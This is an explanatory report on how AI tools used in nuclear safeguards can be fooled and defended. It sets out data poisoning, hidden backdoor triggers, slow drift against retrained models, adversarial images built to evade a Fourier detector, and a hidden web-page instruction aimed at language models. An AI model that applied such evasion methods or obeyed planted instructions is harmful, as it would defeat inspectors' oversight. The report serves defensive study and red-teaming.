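In *The Power of Priors*, Shoman and Honnold tested whether a model could recognise a theft that differed from the ones in its training data. They simulated an enrichment plant with eight halls of centrifuges and recorded 144 readings and estimates every hour for a year. The model was InceptionTime, an established program for classifying data that change over time. It labelled each 200-hour window of data as normal or as showing a loss.

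The test used three patterns of material loss, each totaling one "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed to make a nuclear bomb. The patterns removed material from different places and at progressively slower rates, so pattern 1 was the easiest to detect and pattern 3 the hardest.

Shoman and Honnold measured the results with an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision (*P*) is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of windows with a loss that the model flags. The score is

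F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If there are 10 windows with a loss, and the model raises 8 alarms of which 6 are correct, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. F1 is low if either *P* or *R* is low. A model that raised no false alarms but found only one loss window in a hundred would score 0.02.

| Losses in the training data | Normal operation | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
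| Pattern 1 only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 2 only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 3 only | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The same small loss everywhere | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Random losses everywhere | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The model trained on pattern 1 was almost perfect on pattern 1 and nearly useless on the other two. The model trained on the hardest pattern scored only 0.14 on the easiest, so difficulty alone can't explain these results. When Shoman and Honnold checked which readings had influenced the results, they found that the model trained on pattern 1 relied heavily on two readings from the sensor nearest to the loss in that pattern. Those readings hardly changed when material was lost elsewhere.

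Their other 2022 study, which used four loss patterns in a smaller simulated plant, supports this explanation. A model trained on the first pattern scored 0.84 on another pattern that affected the same location, and 0.00 on the two that did not.

To make the model less dependent on location, Shoman and Honnold trained it on unrealistic losses, in which random amounts of material left every location at once. This raised the scores on the three patterns to 0.41, 0.60 and 0.57, although the model had not been trained on any of them. Training on a small, equal loss at every location gave a slightly higher average score but a lower score on the hardest pattern.

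The improvement came with more false alarms. In a year without losses, every window the model labels normal is normal, so precision is 1 and the score depends only on recall. A score of 0.87 then means that the model correctly labelled 77% of the normal windows and wrongly flagged the other 23%, or about ten a year.

Shoman and Honnold warn that an F1 score is not a probability of detection. A slow theft spans many windows, so the model gets several chances to detect it, but false alarms also add up across windows. If false alarms were independent, a model that wrongly flags 23% of windows would raise at least one alarm in 93% of ten-window stretches with no theft, so inspectors could learn little from a single alarm.

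An operator could therefore defeat such a model without attacking it or knowing anything about it, by removing material in a way its developers had not thought of. The operator would be taking a risk, since it wouldn't know which patterns the developers had used. The ordinary accounts would also still be short by 2 kg, whichever pipe the material left by. These results come from one algorithm and a simulated plant, but the weakness is well known in machine learning.

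Training a model only on data from normal operation would avoid having to guess how a thief might act. According to Shoman and Honnold, earlier attempts were worse at detecting losses than traditional accounting, largely because the models handled measurement errors poorly.

### Corrupting the examples

Data poisoning lets an attacker choose what the model will fail to recognise. The simplest method is to relabel some examples of theft as normal. Kegelmeyer notes that this can lower a model's accuracy without anyone detecting it.

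An attacker can corrupt less of the training data when the event the model must detect is rare. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of normal operation and 20 of diversion. An attacker who relabels 5 of the 20 has changed only 0.05% of the data, but a quarter of the diversion examples. A spot check of 100 random recordings would probably include none of the 5.

The attacker may not need to falsify any data. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), another Idaho study, warns that someone can corrupt a model by manipulating the quantities and groupings of clean data. An operator can do this with genuine readings by repeating a suspicious movement while the model is learning, so that the model treats it as routine.

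A digital twin that keeps learning can also be deceived gradually. Suppose it raises an alarm when a reading differs from its prediction by more than 2.5%, and developers retrain it every month on the latest data. An operator who shifts the reading by 1% a month never triggers the alarm, and after a year the reading is about 13% away from its original value. A twin that was never retrained would raise the alarm in the third month, but it would also raise alarms as equipment aged, which is why developers want to retrain it.

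Simulated training data carry a different risk. Shoman and Honnold had to simulate thefts because data from real plants contain no examples of diversion. A simulation's accuracy depends on facts about the plant, many of which have to come from the operator. Nobody can check a simulated theft against a real one. If several developers share a simulator, an error in it will affect all their models.

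Shoman and Honnold tested the effect of small errors in a simulation by training the model with incorrect average values for readings such as temperature and pressure. It did about as well as before on the loss patterns it had been trained on, because it had barely used those readings. They expect that errors in the mass estimates, which it relied on much more, would have seriously hurt its performance. An operator who wanted to corrupt a simulation would therefore have to falsify the quantities the model relies on, since small errors in the others would have little effect.

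Sample and Eggers explain that poisoning is hard to undo because a model that has learned the wrong lesson from labelled examples has limited opportunity to recover, and attackers can also target corrective training. Researchers had demonstrated every attack that Sample and Eggers listed, but not all would work in real operations, and the pair ranked none above ordinary cybersecurity risks. They wrote this in 2020, when inspectorates used much less machine learning than they do now.

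### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, works normally until it meets a particular signal. The weighted sum from the earlier sections shows how this is possible. Let *z* be the model's usual total for a set of readings, and add one more input *r*, which is 1 when some harmless feature is present and 0 otherwise. The new total is

*z* + *v* · *r*,

where *v* is the weight that the model learns for that feature. An attacker adds training examples in which the feature appears together with a theft, and labels them as normal. Training then makes *v* strongly negative, say −6. A theft with a total of 3 normally scores 0.95. With the feature present, the total falls to −3 and the score to 0.05. Whenever *r* is 0, the extra term vanishes and the model behaves exactly as it would without it.

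Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor unless a test happens to include the trigger. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust* (Schanfein and Rynes, 2022) proposes testing an algorithm's decisions over time to confirm that it still works properly. That should catch a model that gradually gets worse or that somebody has crudely replaced. But a well-chosen trigger could go undetected through years of such tests, because the attacker only has to use it once.

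Kegelmeyer gives an example in which attackers edited the weights of a face recognition model directly, without touching its training data. The model remained 99.35% accurate overall but identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time. A surveillance model with a comparable flaw could recognise every container except one type. Kegelmeyer advises buyers to insist on seeing the training data and the inside of the model, though he admits that few tools exist for inspecting them.

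A plant operator would find it harder to insert a trigger than to set up a misleading routine, because a trigger requires influence over the labels or the model itself. A state has more options. It could work through a supplier or an employee of the developer, or tamper with a model that the developer downloads, which Sample and Eggers include in their list of attacks.

### False documents

Inspectorates also use software to search published information, much of it from sources that a state can influence. Eggers and Sample (2020), in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, list company websites, public records, social media, news and scholarly publications among the sources of open information. They mainly worry that attackers will collect secrets from these sources, but a state can also plant misleading material there.

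A state can conceal a revealing document by publishing similar ones until the software ranks it too low for anybody to read. If an analyst reads the top 20 results and the revealing paper is fifth, 16 decoys that look more relevant will push it to 21st.

A deceiver can cause a false alarm by spreading copies of a single report. Suppose the odds that a rival state has a secret plant are 1 to 1,000, and a news report triples them to 3 to 1,000. If ten websites carry the same report, the odds should stay at 3 to 1,000. But software that treats the copies as ten independent reports will triple the original odds ten times, multiplying them by 59,049, and put the probability of a secret plant at about 98%.

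Language models can also treat part of a document as an instruction. A web page might contain a hidden instruction to describe a site as a fertiliser factory, written in white on a white background so that human readers don't see it. The IAEA's chatbot handles administrative questions, so this would become a safeguards problem only if the agency used such a model to analyse outside documents. Companies train language models on text from the open web, so a planted document could also end up in the training data of a model that an inspectorate adopts years later.

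Sample and Eggers say that people need to verify the output of language software because it is not fully accurate and has trouble with context. An analyst who opens the original sources can notice that a page doesn't support its summary, or that ten reports share the same wording. A well-written false paper from a real institute is harder to catch, because it can mislead the analyst as easily as the software.

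## The case for securing the data and the model first

People who would secure the data and the model first expect attackers to eventually target any AI system worth deceiving. Wendt (2022), in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, admits that there was still little evidence of open attacks on machine learning but expects them to become common soon. He thinks defenders will build up a toolkit of partial defences, as they did against hackers and spam, rather than find a "silver bullet". He wants them to start at once, because waiting until attacks are common would prolong the period in which attackers succeed with impunity.

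Wendt concedes that new attacks had quickly overcome most of the defences proposed by then. Others at Sandia share his concern about timing. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) says developers must consider threats to AI before deploying it in a contested space. Smith and Ingram (2025) warn that attackers are starting to manipulate what AI systems report, for example by flooding them with false positives, and that traditional security assessments often overlook this.

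Attacks have since become easier to document, though not in nuclear monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool a face recognition service in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. It also describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passed 4,600 doubtful cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring, and there was no sign of mathematical optimisation. This sample may leave out the most skilful attackers, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been passed to the analysts.

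Wendt's comparison with spam is encouraging but imperfect. Spam filters improved because they processed huge numbers of real attacks, and each mistake did little harm. An inspectorate may never knowingly see an attack on its software, so it has to produce its own examples, and a single miss could be very serious. However, a plant operator gets very little feedback compared with a spammer, who can test thousands of messages a day. NIST reports that recent attacks on models whose inner workings are secret typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An operator who could learn the result of one attempt a week would need about 19 years to make 1,000 attempts.

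### Proving where the data came from

The most established defence is a digital signature. The camera condenses each image file into a short fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. The inspectorate recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches, and nobody can make a valid signature for the changed image without the secret key. The camera also signs the time and a running number, so that an old recording cannot pass as a new one.

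Anyone who extracts the camera's signing key can sign false images, so the camera needs a tamper-evident housing, which shows damage if someone opens it. Gastelum and colleagues list tamper indication, data authentication and encryption among Sandia's work for safeguards. Together, these measures protect data in transmission and make it harder to interfere with the sensor unnoticed. They could also let inspectors use more of the operators' own data. Grimes and colleagues explain that inspectors make only limited use of these data, partly because it is hard to be sure nobody has tampered with them.

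Even so, a valid signature proves only that a particular camera took the picture, not that the scene was honest.

Equipment can also be insecure from the start. In *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, El-Khatib and Madani (2026) warn that suppliers of networked sensors for nuclear power plants may leave passwords in a device's code, and that overly strict validation can delay security updates. Updates to safeguards equipment probably face similar delays, since both the inspectorate and the state have reason to examine any change.

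The same techniques can protect training data and the model itself. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* include securing the supply chain and tracking digital assets. *Joint Guidance*, written by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre with the US National Security Agency and other partners, covers data security during development, testing and operation. But a signature on a training file shows only that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it, not that the examples were sound to begin with.

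If signing works, an attacker cannot alter the pixels of a plant camera's images in transit. Making the model more resistant to such changes therefore matters most where signing is missing or has failed, such as with satellite images from a third party or on a compromised computer that handles images after the signature check.

### Training the model on altered images

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is learning. At each step, the developers work out the most damaging small change to a training image, then adjust the model so that it still gives the right answer. In mathematical terms, they choose the weights *w* to

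minimise the average of max *L*(*w*; *x* + *δ*, *y*), with no pixel changed by more than *ε*.

Here *x* is the image, *δ* is the change to it, *y* is the correct label and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker chooses the change that makes *L* as large as possible, and the developers train the model to keep that maximum as small as possible.

In the earlier example of a weighted sum, the sizes of the weights added up to 100, so changing every pixel by 0.02 lowered the total by 2, from 1 to −1. Suppose adversarial training makes the model rely on fewer pixels and reduces that sum to 40. The same attack now lowers the total by only 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, and the score stays above 0.5. The model is harder to fool because it no longer uses many faint clues, but some of those clues were useful, so it will probably make more mistakes on ordinary images.

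Published results show both effects. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) checked the accuracy of four strong models on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The table gives the results for those four and for the model that *VanillaBench* found most robust on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. All five were tested against AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks.

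| Model | Pictures | Largest change to a pixel | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels | 71.0% | 42.2% |

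In the first two rows, the attack made the model misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it had otherwise classified correctly. That is far below the 100% success rate that Farley and Katinas reported against an undefended model at Sandia, although the images and attacks were different. The lower rate is less reassuring if the attacker has a copy of the model, because they can check in advance which images will work and wait for one of them.

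The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison classified 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust one. We can't use results on pictures of cats and lorries to predict error rates for fuel casks. But if a surveillance tool's accuracy fell by the same 5.9 points, and all the added errors were false alarms, it would flag about 41 extra events out of 700, whereas the European tool described earlier flags only 11.

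Researchers are still improving defenses against adversarial attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarial training that raised a small network's accuracy under attack by 4.99%, with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

Adversarial training protects against changes made to the image file between the camera and the model, but only changes of roughly the kind and size used in training. To test their four models on a different kind of image, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the models confidently disagree. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model agreed with individual people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of the other participants agreed with those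 choices at least 85% of the time.

The study's design explains part of this result, because the two models always gave opposite answers. Whenever one agreed with a person, the other disagreed, so their average agreement had to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. A model that resists tiny changes can therefore still misread a picture that most people would classify correctly.

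### Looking for traces of an alteration

Defenders can also inspect each image for signs of tampering without changing the model. Farley and Katinas demonstrated a countermeasure of this kind on images of uranium cylinders. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of brightness. Long waves represent broad shapes and shading, while short waves represent changes from one pixel to the next.

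A row of eight pixels from an image of a plain grey wall, each with a brightness of 0.5, contains no fast waves. If an attacker adds 0.02 to one pixel, subtracts it from the next, and so on along the row, the row looks almost the same to a person, but the transform shows a wave of height 0.02 at the fastest possible rate. A detector can flag images with unusually strong fast waves, but it needs a threshold because camera noise and fine detail also produce them.

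Like adversarial training, this test protects the image file. It cannot detect a printed patch or a tarpaulin, because these are real objects in an authentic photograph. The test works best against an attacker who does not know about it.

An attacker who does know can include the test in the search for a suitable change, by adding a third term to the Carlini and Wagner formula:

minimise ‖*δ*‖² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) + *d* · *g*(*x* + *δ*).

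The function *g* measures how far the image exceeds the detector's threshold and is zero if the image passes. The constant *d* sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection.

The smallest successful attack on the weighted sum changed each pixel by about 0.01. If slow waves account for half of the model's sensitivity, measured by its squared weights, an attack that uses only slow waves has to be √2 times as large, about 0.014 per pixel. That is fewer than four of the 256 brightness levels, so the attack passes the test and remains hard to see.

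NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences by designing attacks specifically for them. A detector is another classifier, so an attacker can treat it and the original model as one larger model to fool. NIST also cites research finding that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that withstands them. A high detection rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an opponent who has studied it.

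The Fourier test is still useful because it takes few resources and could catch someone who downloads a standard attack and never learns that the inspectorate uses the test. But an inspectorate should not count on the test staying secret for decades.

### Randomised smoothing

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about them. In randomised smoothing, for example, the software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the model classify them all, and uses the most common answer. A tiny deliberate change has little effect on that answer because the much larger random changes mostly mask it.

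NIST credits the method to Lecuyer and colleagues and a later improvement to Cohen and colleagues. If *p*_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up, no change smaller than the certified radius

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

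With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is

*R* = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58.

If the noise confuses the model and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the radius shrinks to 0.21.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a radius of 0.58 allows every pixel to change by 0.0058, or about one and a half brightness levels. The two attacks on the weighted sum had sizes of 2 and just over 1, so the guarantee would cover neither. Extending the guarantee to a radius of 2 with the same probabilities would require raising the noise to 0.86, which is most of the range between black and white, and few models could recognise a cask through that much noise.

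Smoothing guarantees its answer only against tiny changes to an image, and a printed patch is far too large a change. A patch that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each has a size of √400 × 0.5 = 10. With a decoy, the image is unaltered, but the model may misclassify it with high confidence. Smoothing would then certify that no tiny change can correct the wrong answer.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, because the software must run the model on many copies of each image to estimate the probabilities precisely. With 10,000 copies per image, one image from each of 700 events would require 7 million runs. NIST adds that smoothing reduces accuracy and usually certifies only some of the images in a test.

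Formal verification proves, without random sampling, that no change within a set limit can alter the answer. The proof is short for the original weighted sum. Changing every pixel by up to 0.009 can lower the total by at most 0.9, so a total of 1 stays positive. Deep networks have many layers of such sums with other operations between them, and NIST says the methods require a lot of computation and do not scale well.

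Researchers have also built noise into the network itself. In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) describe an Oak Ridge method for classifying spectrograms, pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time, and say it greatly improves robustness to random and adversarial noise. Accuracy rose from 25% to 41% at one noise level but fell from 56% to 53% at another. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 signals. If so, the largest gain was five more signals classified correctly, and the fall was one fewer.

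### Keeping the training examples clean

None of these methods helps much if the model learned from corrupt examples. NIST describes several ways to clean training data, including removing examples that look unlike the rest and leaving out any example that makes the model less accurate when developers add it.

Both methods suit safeguards poorly. Real diversions are rare and unusual, so a filter that removes unusual examples may remove the ones the model most needs. The operator who makes a suspicious movement routine creates the opposite problem, because the many corrupt examples look ordinary. NIST says that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and stealthy poisoning is harder to find.

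Developers can limit the damage by training several models and letting them vote. If they divide the training data into 11 parts and train one model on each, a corrupted example can affect only the model trained on that part. If the models vote 9 to 2 that a cask has moved, an attacker has to change four votes to reverse the result, which means corrupting examples in at least four parts. But if the developers have only 20 examples of diversion, each model gets about two, which is probably too few to learn from.

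Even clean training data can leave out the method a thief will use. Shoman and Honnold found that a model trained on one pattern of loss almost completely missed others. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards* addresses this problem with a simulated diverter.

Reactors emit vast numbers of antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost any shielding. In theory, a detector outside could use them to check the nuclear material in a reactor's core. In the study's simulation, one program acts as the diverter and learns which theft is most threatening, including which fuel to take and what to replace it with. Another program trains a classifier to recognise that theft. The diverter then looks for a new weakness, and the cycle repeats.

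Suppose a thief has two routes. A classifier trained only on route A catches 90% of thefts there but only 10% on route B, so a well-informed thief takes B and succeeds 90% of the time. Training on both routes might produce a classifier that catches 60% on each. It would catch fewer thefts on route A, but the thief's best chance of success would fall from 90% to 40%.

In the study's test, the models became only "semi-robust" to the simulated diversions and performed worse than statistical classifiers. Results from models trained for particular diversions suggested room for improvement. The simulated diverter helps with gaps in the training data, but it can choose only from the thefts its developers made possible, and everything it learns depends on their simulation of the reactor. So far, the evidence gives an inspectorate little reason to replace simpler statistical methods with this approach.

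### Cross-checking the sensors

A staged scene can pass every defence so far, since the image is authentic and nobody has altered the model. Cross-checking addresses this by comparing instruments that measure different things. Suppose that a camera, a scale and a radiation detector watch the same doorway, and that a deceiver can fool each of them with a probability of 0.2. If the three failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

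0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If one decoy fools all three whenever it fools any of them, the probability is 20%, no better than with a single sensor. The truth will often lie in between. Suppose that a quarter of attempts use such a decoy and the rest meet independent sensors. The probability of complete failure is then

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

Adding a fourth sensor of the same quality lowers this only to 5.1%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared decoy. The inspectorate would gain more from a sensor that the decoy can't fool. The same painted cylinder will deceive two cameras from different makers, even though their electronics are independent.

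The inspectorate also has to decide how many sensors must raise an alarm before it investigates. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others. If one alarm is enough, the system misses 0.8% of independent deceptions but needlessly investigates 14.3% of ordinary cases. If two are required, needless investigations fall to 0.7% of ordinary cases, but misses rise to 10.4%.

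If the software feeds all the sensor readings into one model, the deceiver again has only one model to fool. NIST reports mixed results for models that combine several kinds of data. Some studies found them more resilient, while others showed that an attacker could target all the inputs at once. Separate models are safer in this respect, as long as a simple rule compares their answers.

The NCSC recommends designing the whole system so that a fooled model cannot cause a catastrophic failure, for example by placing fixed rules on top of the model. For safeguards, one such rule could bar the software from dismissing footage recorded near a broken seal, however low the model's score. This rule would not help when the seals are intact.

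### Attacking the system before someone else does

Developers normally test a model on examples held back during training. Anderson and colleagues explain why this can mislead in non-proliferation work, where events are rare and mistakes have serious consequences. Developers who repeatedly use the same test data also gradually fit the model to that data, which makes the model look better than it is.

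Even a perfect test result may prove little. If a model catches all 20 test diversions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that future diversions will resemble the test cases, and a deceiver will try to make theirs different.

In red-team testing, specialists try to deceive the system before anyone relies on it, and they can attack it at any point, including the scene being monitored. Sandia's safeguards work includes similar vulnerability assessments, and NIST wants developers to test every new defence against attackers who know about it. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated might have attracted less confidence if their inventors had tested them this way.

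A red team should test simple tricks as well as mathematical attacks. The people who tried to get past the web-page detector cropped and blurred their images, and an operator might start by hiding things under a tarpaulin. The team should also check why the model gives an answer that looks correct. Anderson and colleagues describe a general-purpose image model that appeared to focus on the vertical stripes an expert would look for in a spectrogram, but had classified the signal as "curtains".

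Red-team testing can find weaknesses, but it cannot prove that none remain. The team may lack the operator's knowledge of the plant or not think of the right trick. The findings also become less reliable whenever developers retrain the model or someone moves a camera. In the European system, where each camera view has its own classifier, no inspectorate has the resources to run a full red-team exercise on every classifier.

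Official advice broadly supports Wendt's toolkit. NIST considers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences against altered inputs, but warns that many defences are based on practical experience and have not been proven secure. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports that the NCSC still regards standard cybersecurity controls as the foundation, because many defences specific to machine learning are not yet mature or widely used. An inspectorate with a limited budget should therefore pay for signed data and secure equipment before a more robust model. It also needs independent sensors early on to expose decoys.

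## The case for relying on people and machines working together

Even with signed data and a robust model, some deception will get through, because the operator controls the scene in front of the camera. People who favour human-machine teams think the best remaining protection is a reviewer who knows things the software doesn't. The software can check every image from every camera without getting tired, while the reviewer can remember that the operator reported a broken crane last month, wonder why the lights always fail on delivery days, and consider what the operator has to gain. An operator would need a trick that works on both, which should be harder than fooling either alone.

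Few people who make this case want to do without the software. Xinhua reported that the IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras. If each took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce more than 70 million pictures a year, and looking at each picture for five seconds would keep about 60 people busy full time.

### What people know that the model does not

In February 2021, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the country's nuclear weapons and non-proliferation programmes, held an online workshop on AI for proliferation detection, attended by more than 250 people. In a keynote summarised by Borders and colleagues, Emma Hague, chief data scientist for foreign nuclear programmes at the Department of Energy's intelligence office, argued that intelligence analysis is inherently human because intelligence is by definition what people think. Analysts deal in likelihoods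 and avoid absolute conclusions, and in her view a model that doesn't fit the way they work will fall out of use.

Hague's definition of who produces intelligence doesn't show that people are good at noticing deception, but one of the workshop's technical talks gives better support for her view. Tom Reichardt's team at Sandia wanted to estimate a research reactor's power from the sound of its cooling equipment. Their model worked out how many fans were running, and how fast, with more than 96% success. But the fans did not directly track the reactor's power, because the weather affects how well a cooling tower sheds heat. The power estimates became reliable only after the team added a model of the heat flows and local weather data. Without that knowledge, software could overestimate the reactor's power on a hot afternoon.

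The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because once the team had added the physics to the software, people were no longer the only ones who could apply it. The IAEA's 2025 workshop described AI as moving from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally autonomous agent. As developers give models more weather data, trade records and operators' declarations, people's advantage in understanding context will probably shrink.

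An analyst's suspicion of motives may be harder to automate. Angela Sheffield, an NNSA programme manager, told the 2021 workshop that adversaries may disguise their activities and that simulated training data cannot cover every route to a weapon. A classifier measures how closely an image resembles its training examples, while an analyst can ask how they would hide a cask if they ran the plant, and then look for signs that someone has done so.

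Official statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support having people and machines work together. The IAEA says AI can make up for human limitations such as poor memory, but people still have to validate its output and keep control of safeguards findings. The Joint Research Centre says inspectors who use the European video tool keep full control over each review's outcome. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NNSA Eyes Human-Machine Teaming to Boost Mission Efficiency*, the NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, argues that people cannot handle cybersecurity without "smart machines". His examples are cybersecurity and machine maintenance, so they provide little evidence about detecting a deceptive plant operator. None of these statements gives a figure for how often a team catches deception.

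### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot complete an action until a person approves it, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. Officials usually promise a human in the loop, but that promise may cover only one of the two kinds of decision a review tool makes.

In the European example, an inspector decides what each of the 11 flagged events shows, so a human is in the loop for alerts. The software passes over the other 689, and those decisions, which are the ones people exploit to conceal something, stand unless someone chooses to look at the events. A human is therefore at best on the loop for them.

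Having people on the loop, where they supervise the AI but don't approve each decision, is less worrying in safeguards than in warning of nuclear attack. A safeguards inspector can reopen a video clip weeks after the AI dismissed it, if someone has kept the clip and there is a reason to look.

### A team reviewing surveillance video

Suppose an inspectorate has six months of footage from a camera above a spent fuel pool, with 700 events in it. The software scores them all and flags 11. This catches, for example, an operator who moved a cask at three in the morning and hoped that a bored inspector would skip that part of the recording, but not a scene or file that someone has designed to get a low score.

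An analyst then opens the 11 flagged clips and compares them with the operator's declaration. If a printed pattern has made the software report a cask, the analyst will see a wall with a pattern on it, and the deception fails. The analyst can also spot a real movement that the operator didn't declare. A good dummy cask would probably get past both the software and the analyst.

Next, a second person searches a random sample of the 689 unflagged clips. This step can catch machine-only concealment, such as a cask in plain view that the software has scored as an empty room. The job should go to someone else because the first analyst has already seen which clips the software flagged. Using two people also makes it harder for an operator to succeed by bribing one of them.

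The second reviewer could search for specific objects as well as watch random clips. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes surveillance review tools that respond to text prompts. A reviewer could use one to look for a tarpaulin or a yellow cylinder, whether or not the first model had flagged one. The researchers tried their toolkit in a training exercise, running object detection overnight and presenting the results on the last day. The participants liked the text prompts, but that doesn't show that the tools resist deception.

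Doubtful clips go to a senior reviewer, who can compare footage from several cameras over several months. A burst of false alarms before every delivery might mean that someone is trying to wear out the analysts. If a suspicious movement became routine just as the inspectorate was collecting training images, the operator may have been poisoning the data. The senior reviewer can also check the footage against seals, radiation readings and shipping records, which may expose spoofing if the operator has falsified only some of this evidence.

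If doubts remain, the inspectorate can send an inspector to weigh the cylinder, look under the tarpaulin or take a radiation measurement. Only this step reliably exposes a good decoy, and it works only if the inspector arrives before the operator puts the real object back.

If inspectors visited only when someone had a doubt, a decoy that fooled the software, both analysts and the senior reviewer would never prompt a visit. The inspectorate therefore has to choose some visits at random, for the same reason it samples unflagged clips.

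### How many unflagged clips to check

Suppose that 1% of unflagged images are deceptive and that a person would recognise every one of them. A single random image has a 99% chance of being harmless. The chance that *n* random images are all harmless is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one deceptive image is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

To make this at least 95%, *n* has to be at least log 0.05 / log 0.99, or 298.1. The reviewer therefore needs 299 images. For a large collection, this number depends on the share of deceptive images and hardly at all on how many images there are, so 299 checks would be enough for one million images or 70 million. If deception is rarer, the work grows quickly:

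| Share of unflagged images that are deceptive and recognisable | Random checks for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Reviewers will not recognise every deceptive image in their sample. If they recognise 80%, the share of images that are deceptive and that they would recognise falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 373. Measuring the actual recognition rate requires experiments with real reviewers.

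A reviewer who samples clips from a single camera is more likely to catch a trick that the operator uses often than one it uses once. If 7 of the 689 unflagged clips are deceptive, or about 1%, the reviewer needs only about 240 checks for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because each harmless clip they set aside leaves fewer to search. But if the operator needs to hide just one movement, 299 checks have only a 43% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require watching 655 of the 689 clips.

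An operator who takes material in small amounts has to succeed many times. If reviewers check a fifth of the unflagged clips and the operator needs eight separate removals, the chance that they draw at least one is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83.

An operator who knows about the sampling may take everything at once, but seals and material accounts are more likely to reveal a large removal.

At least part of the sample should be drawn at random from all the clips, in a way the operator cannot predict. Sampling only the clips that scored just below the threshold, where the software was least sure, would find ordinary mistakes efficiently. But someone with a copy of the model can push a clip's score far below the threshold, and this sample would miss it.

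### Helping reviewers disagree with the software

A reviewer who accepts whatever the software reports adds nothing to it. Several design choices make it easier to disagree.

One way to help analysts catch errors is to show them the reason for an alert. With the weighted sum from the earlier sections, the program can display how much each pixel added to the total and colour the largest contributions red. If the red area covers a poster and not the cask, the analyst has reason to be suspicious. Slides from an IAEA technical meeting confirm that methods exist to visualise the logic of surveillance AI. In *Explainable AI* (2021), a feature from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the researcher Mark Greaves argues that people need explanations to check a system's conclusions and correct for gaps in its scarce training data.

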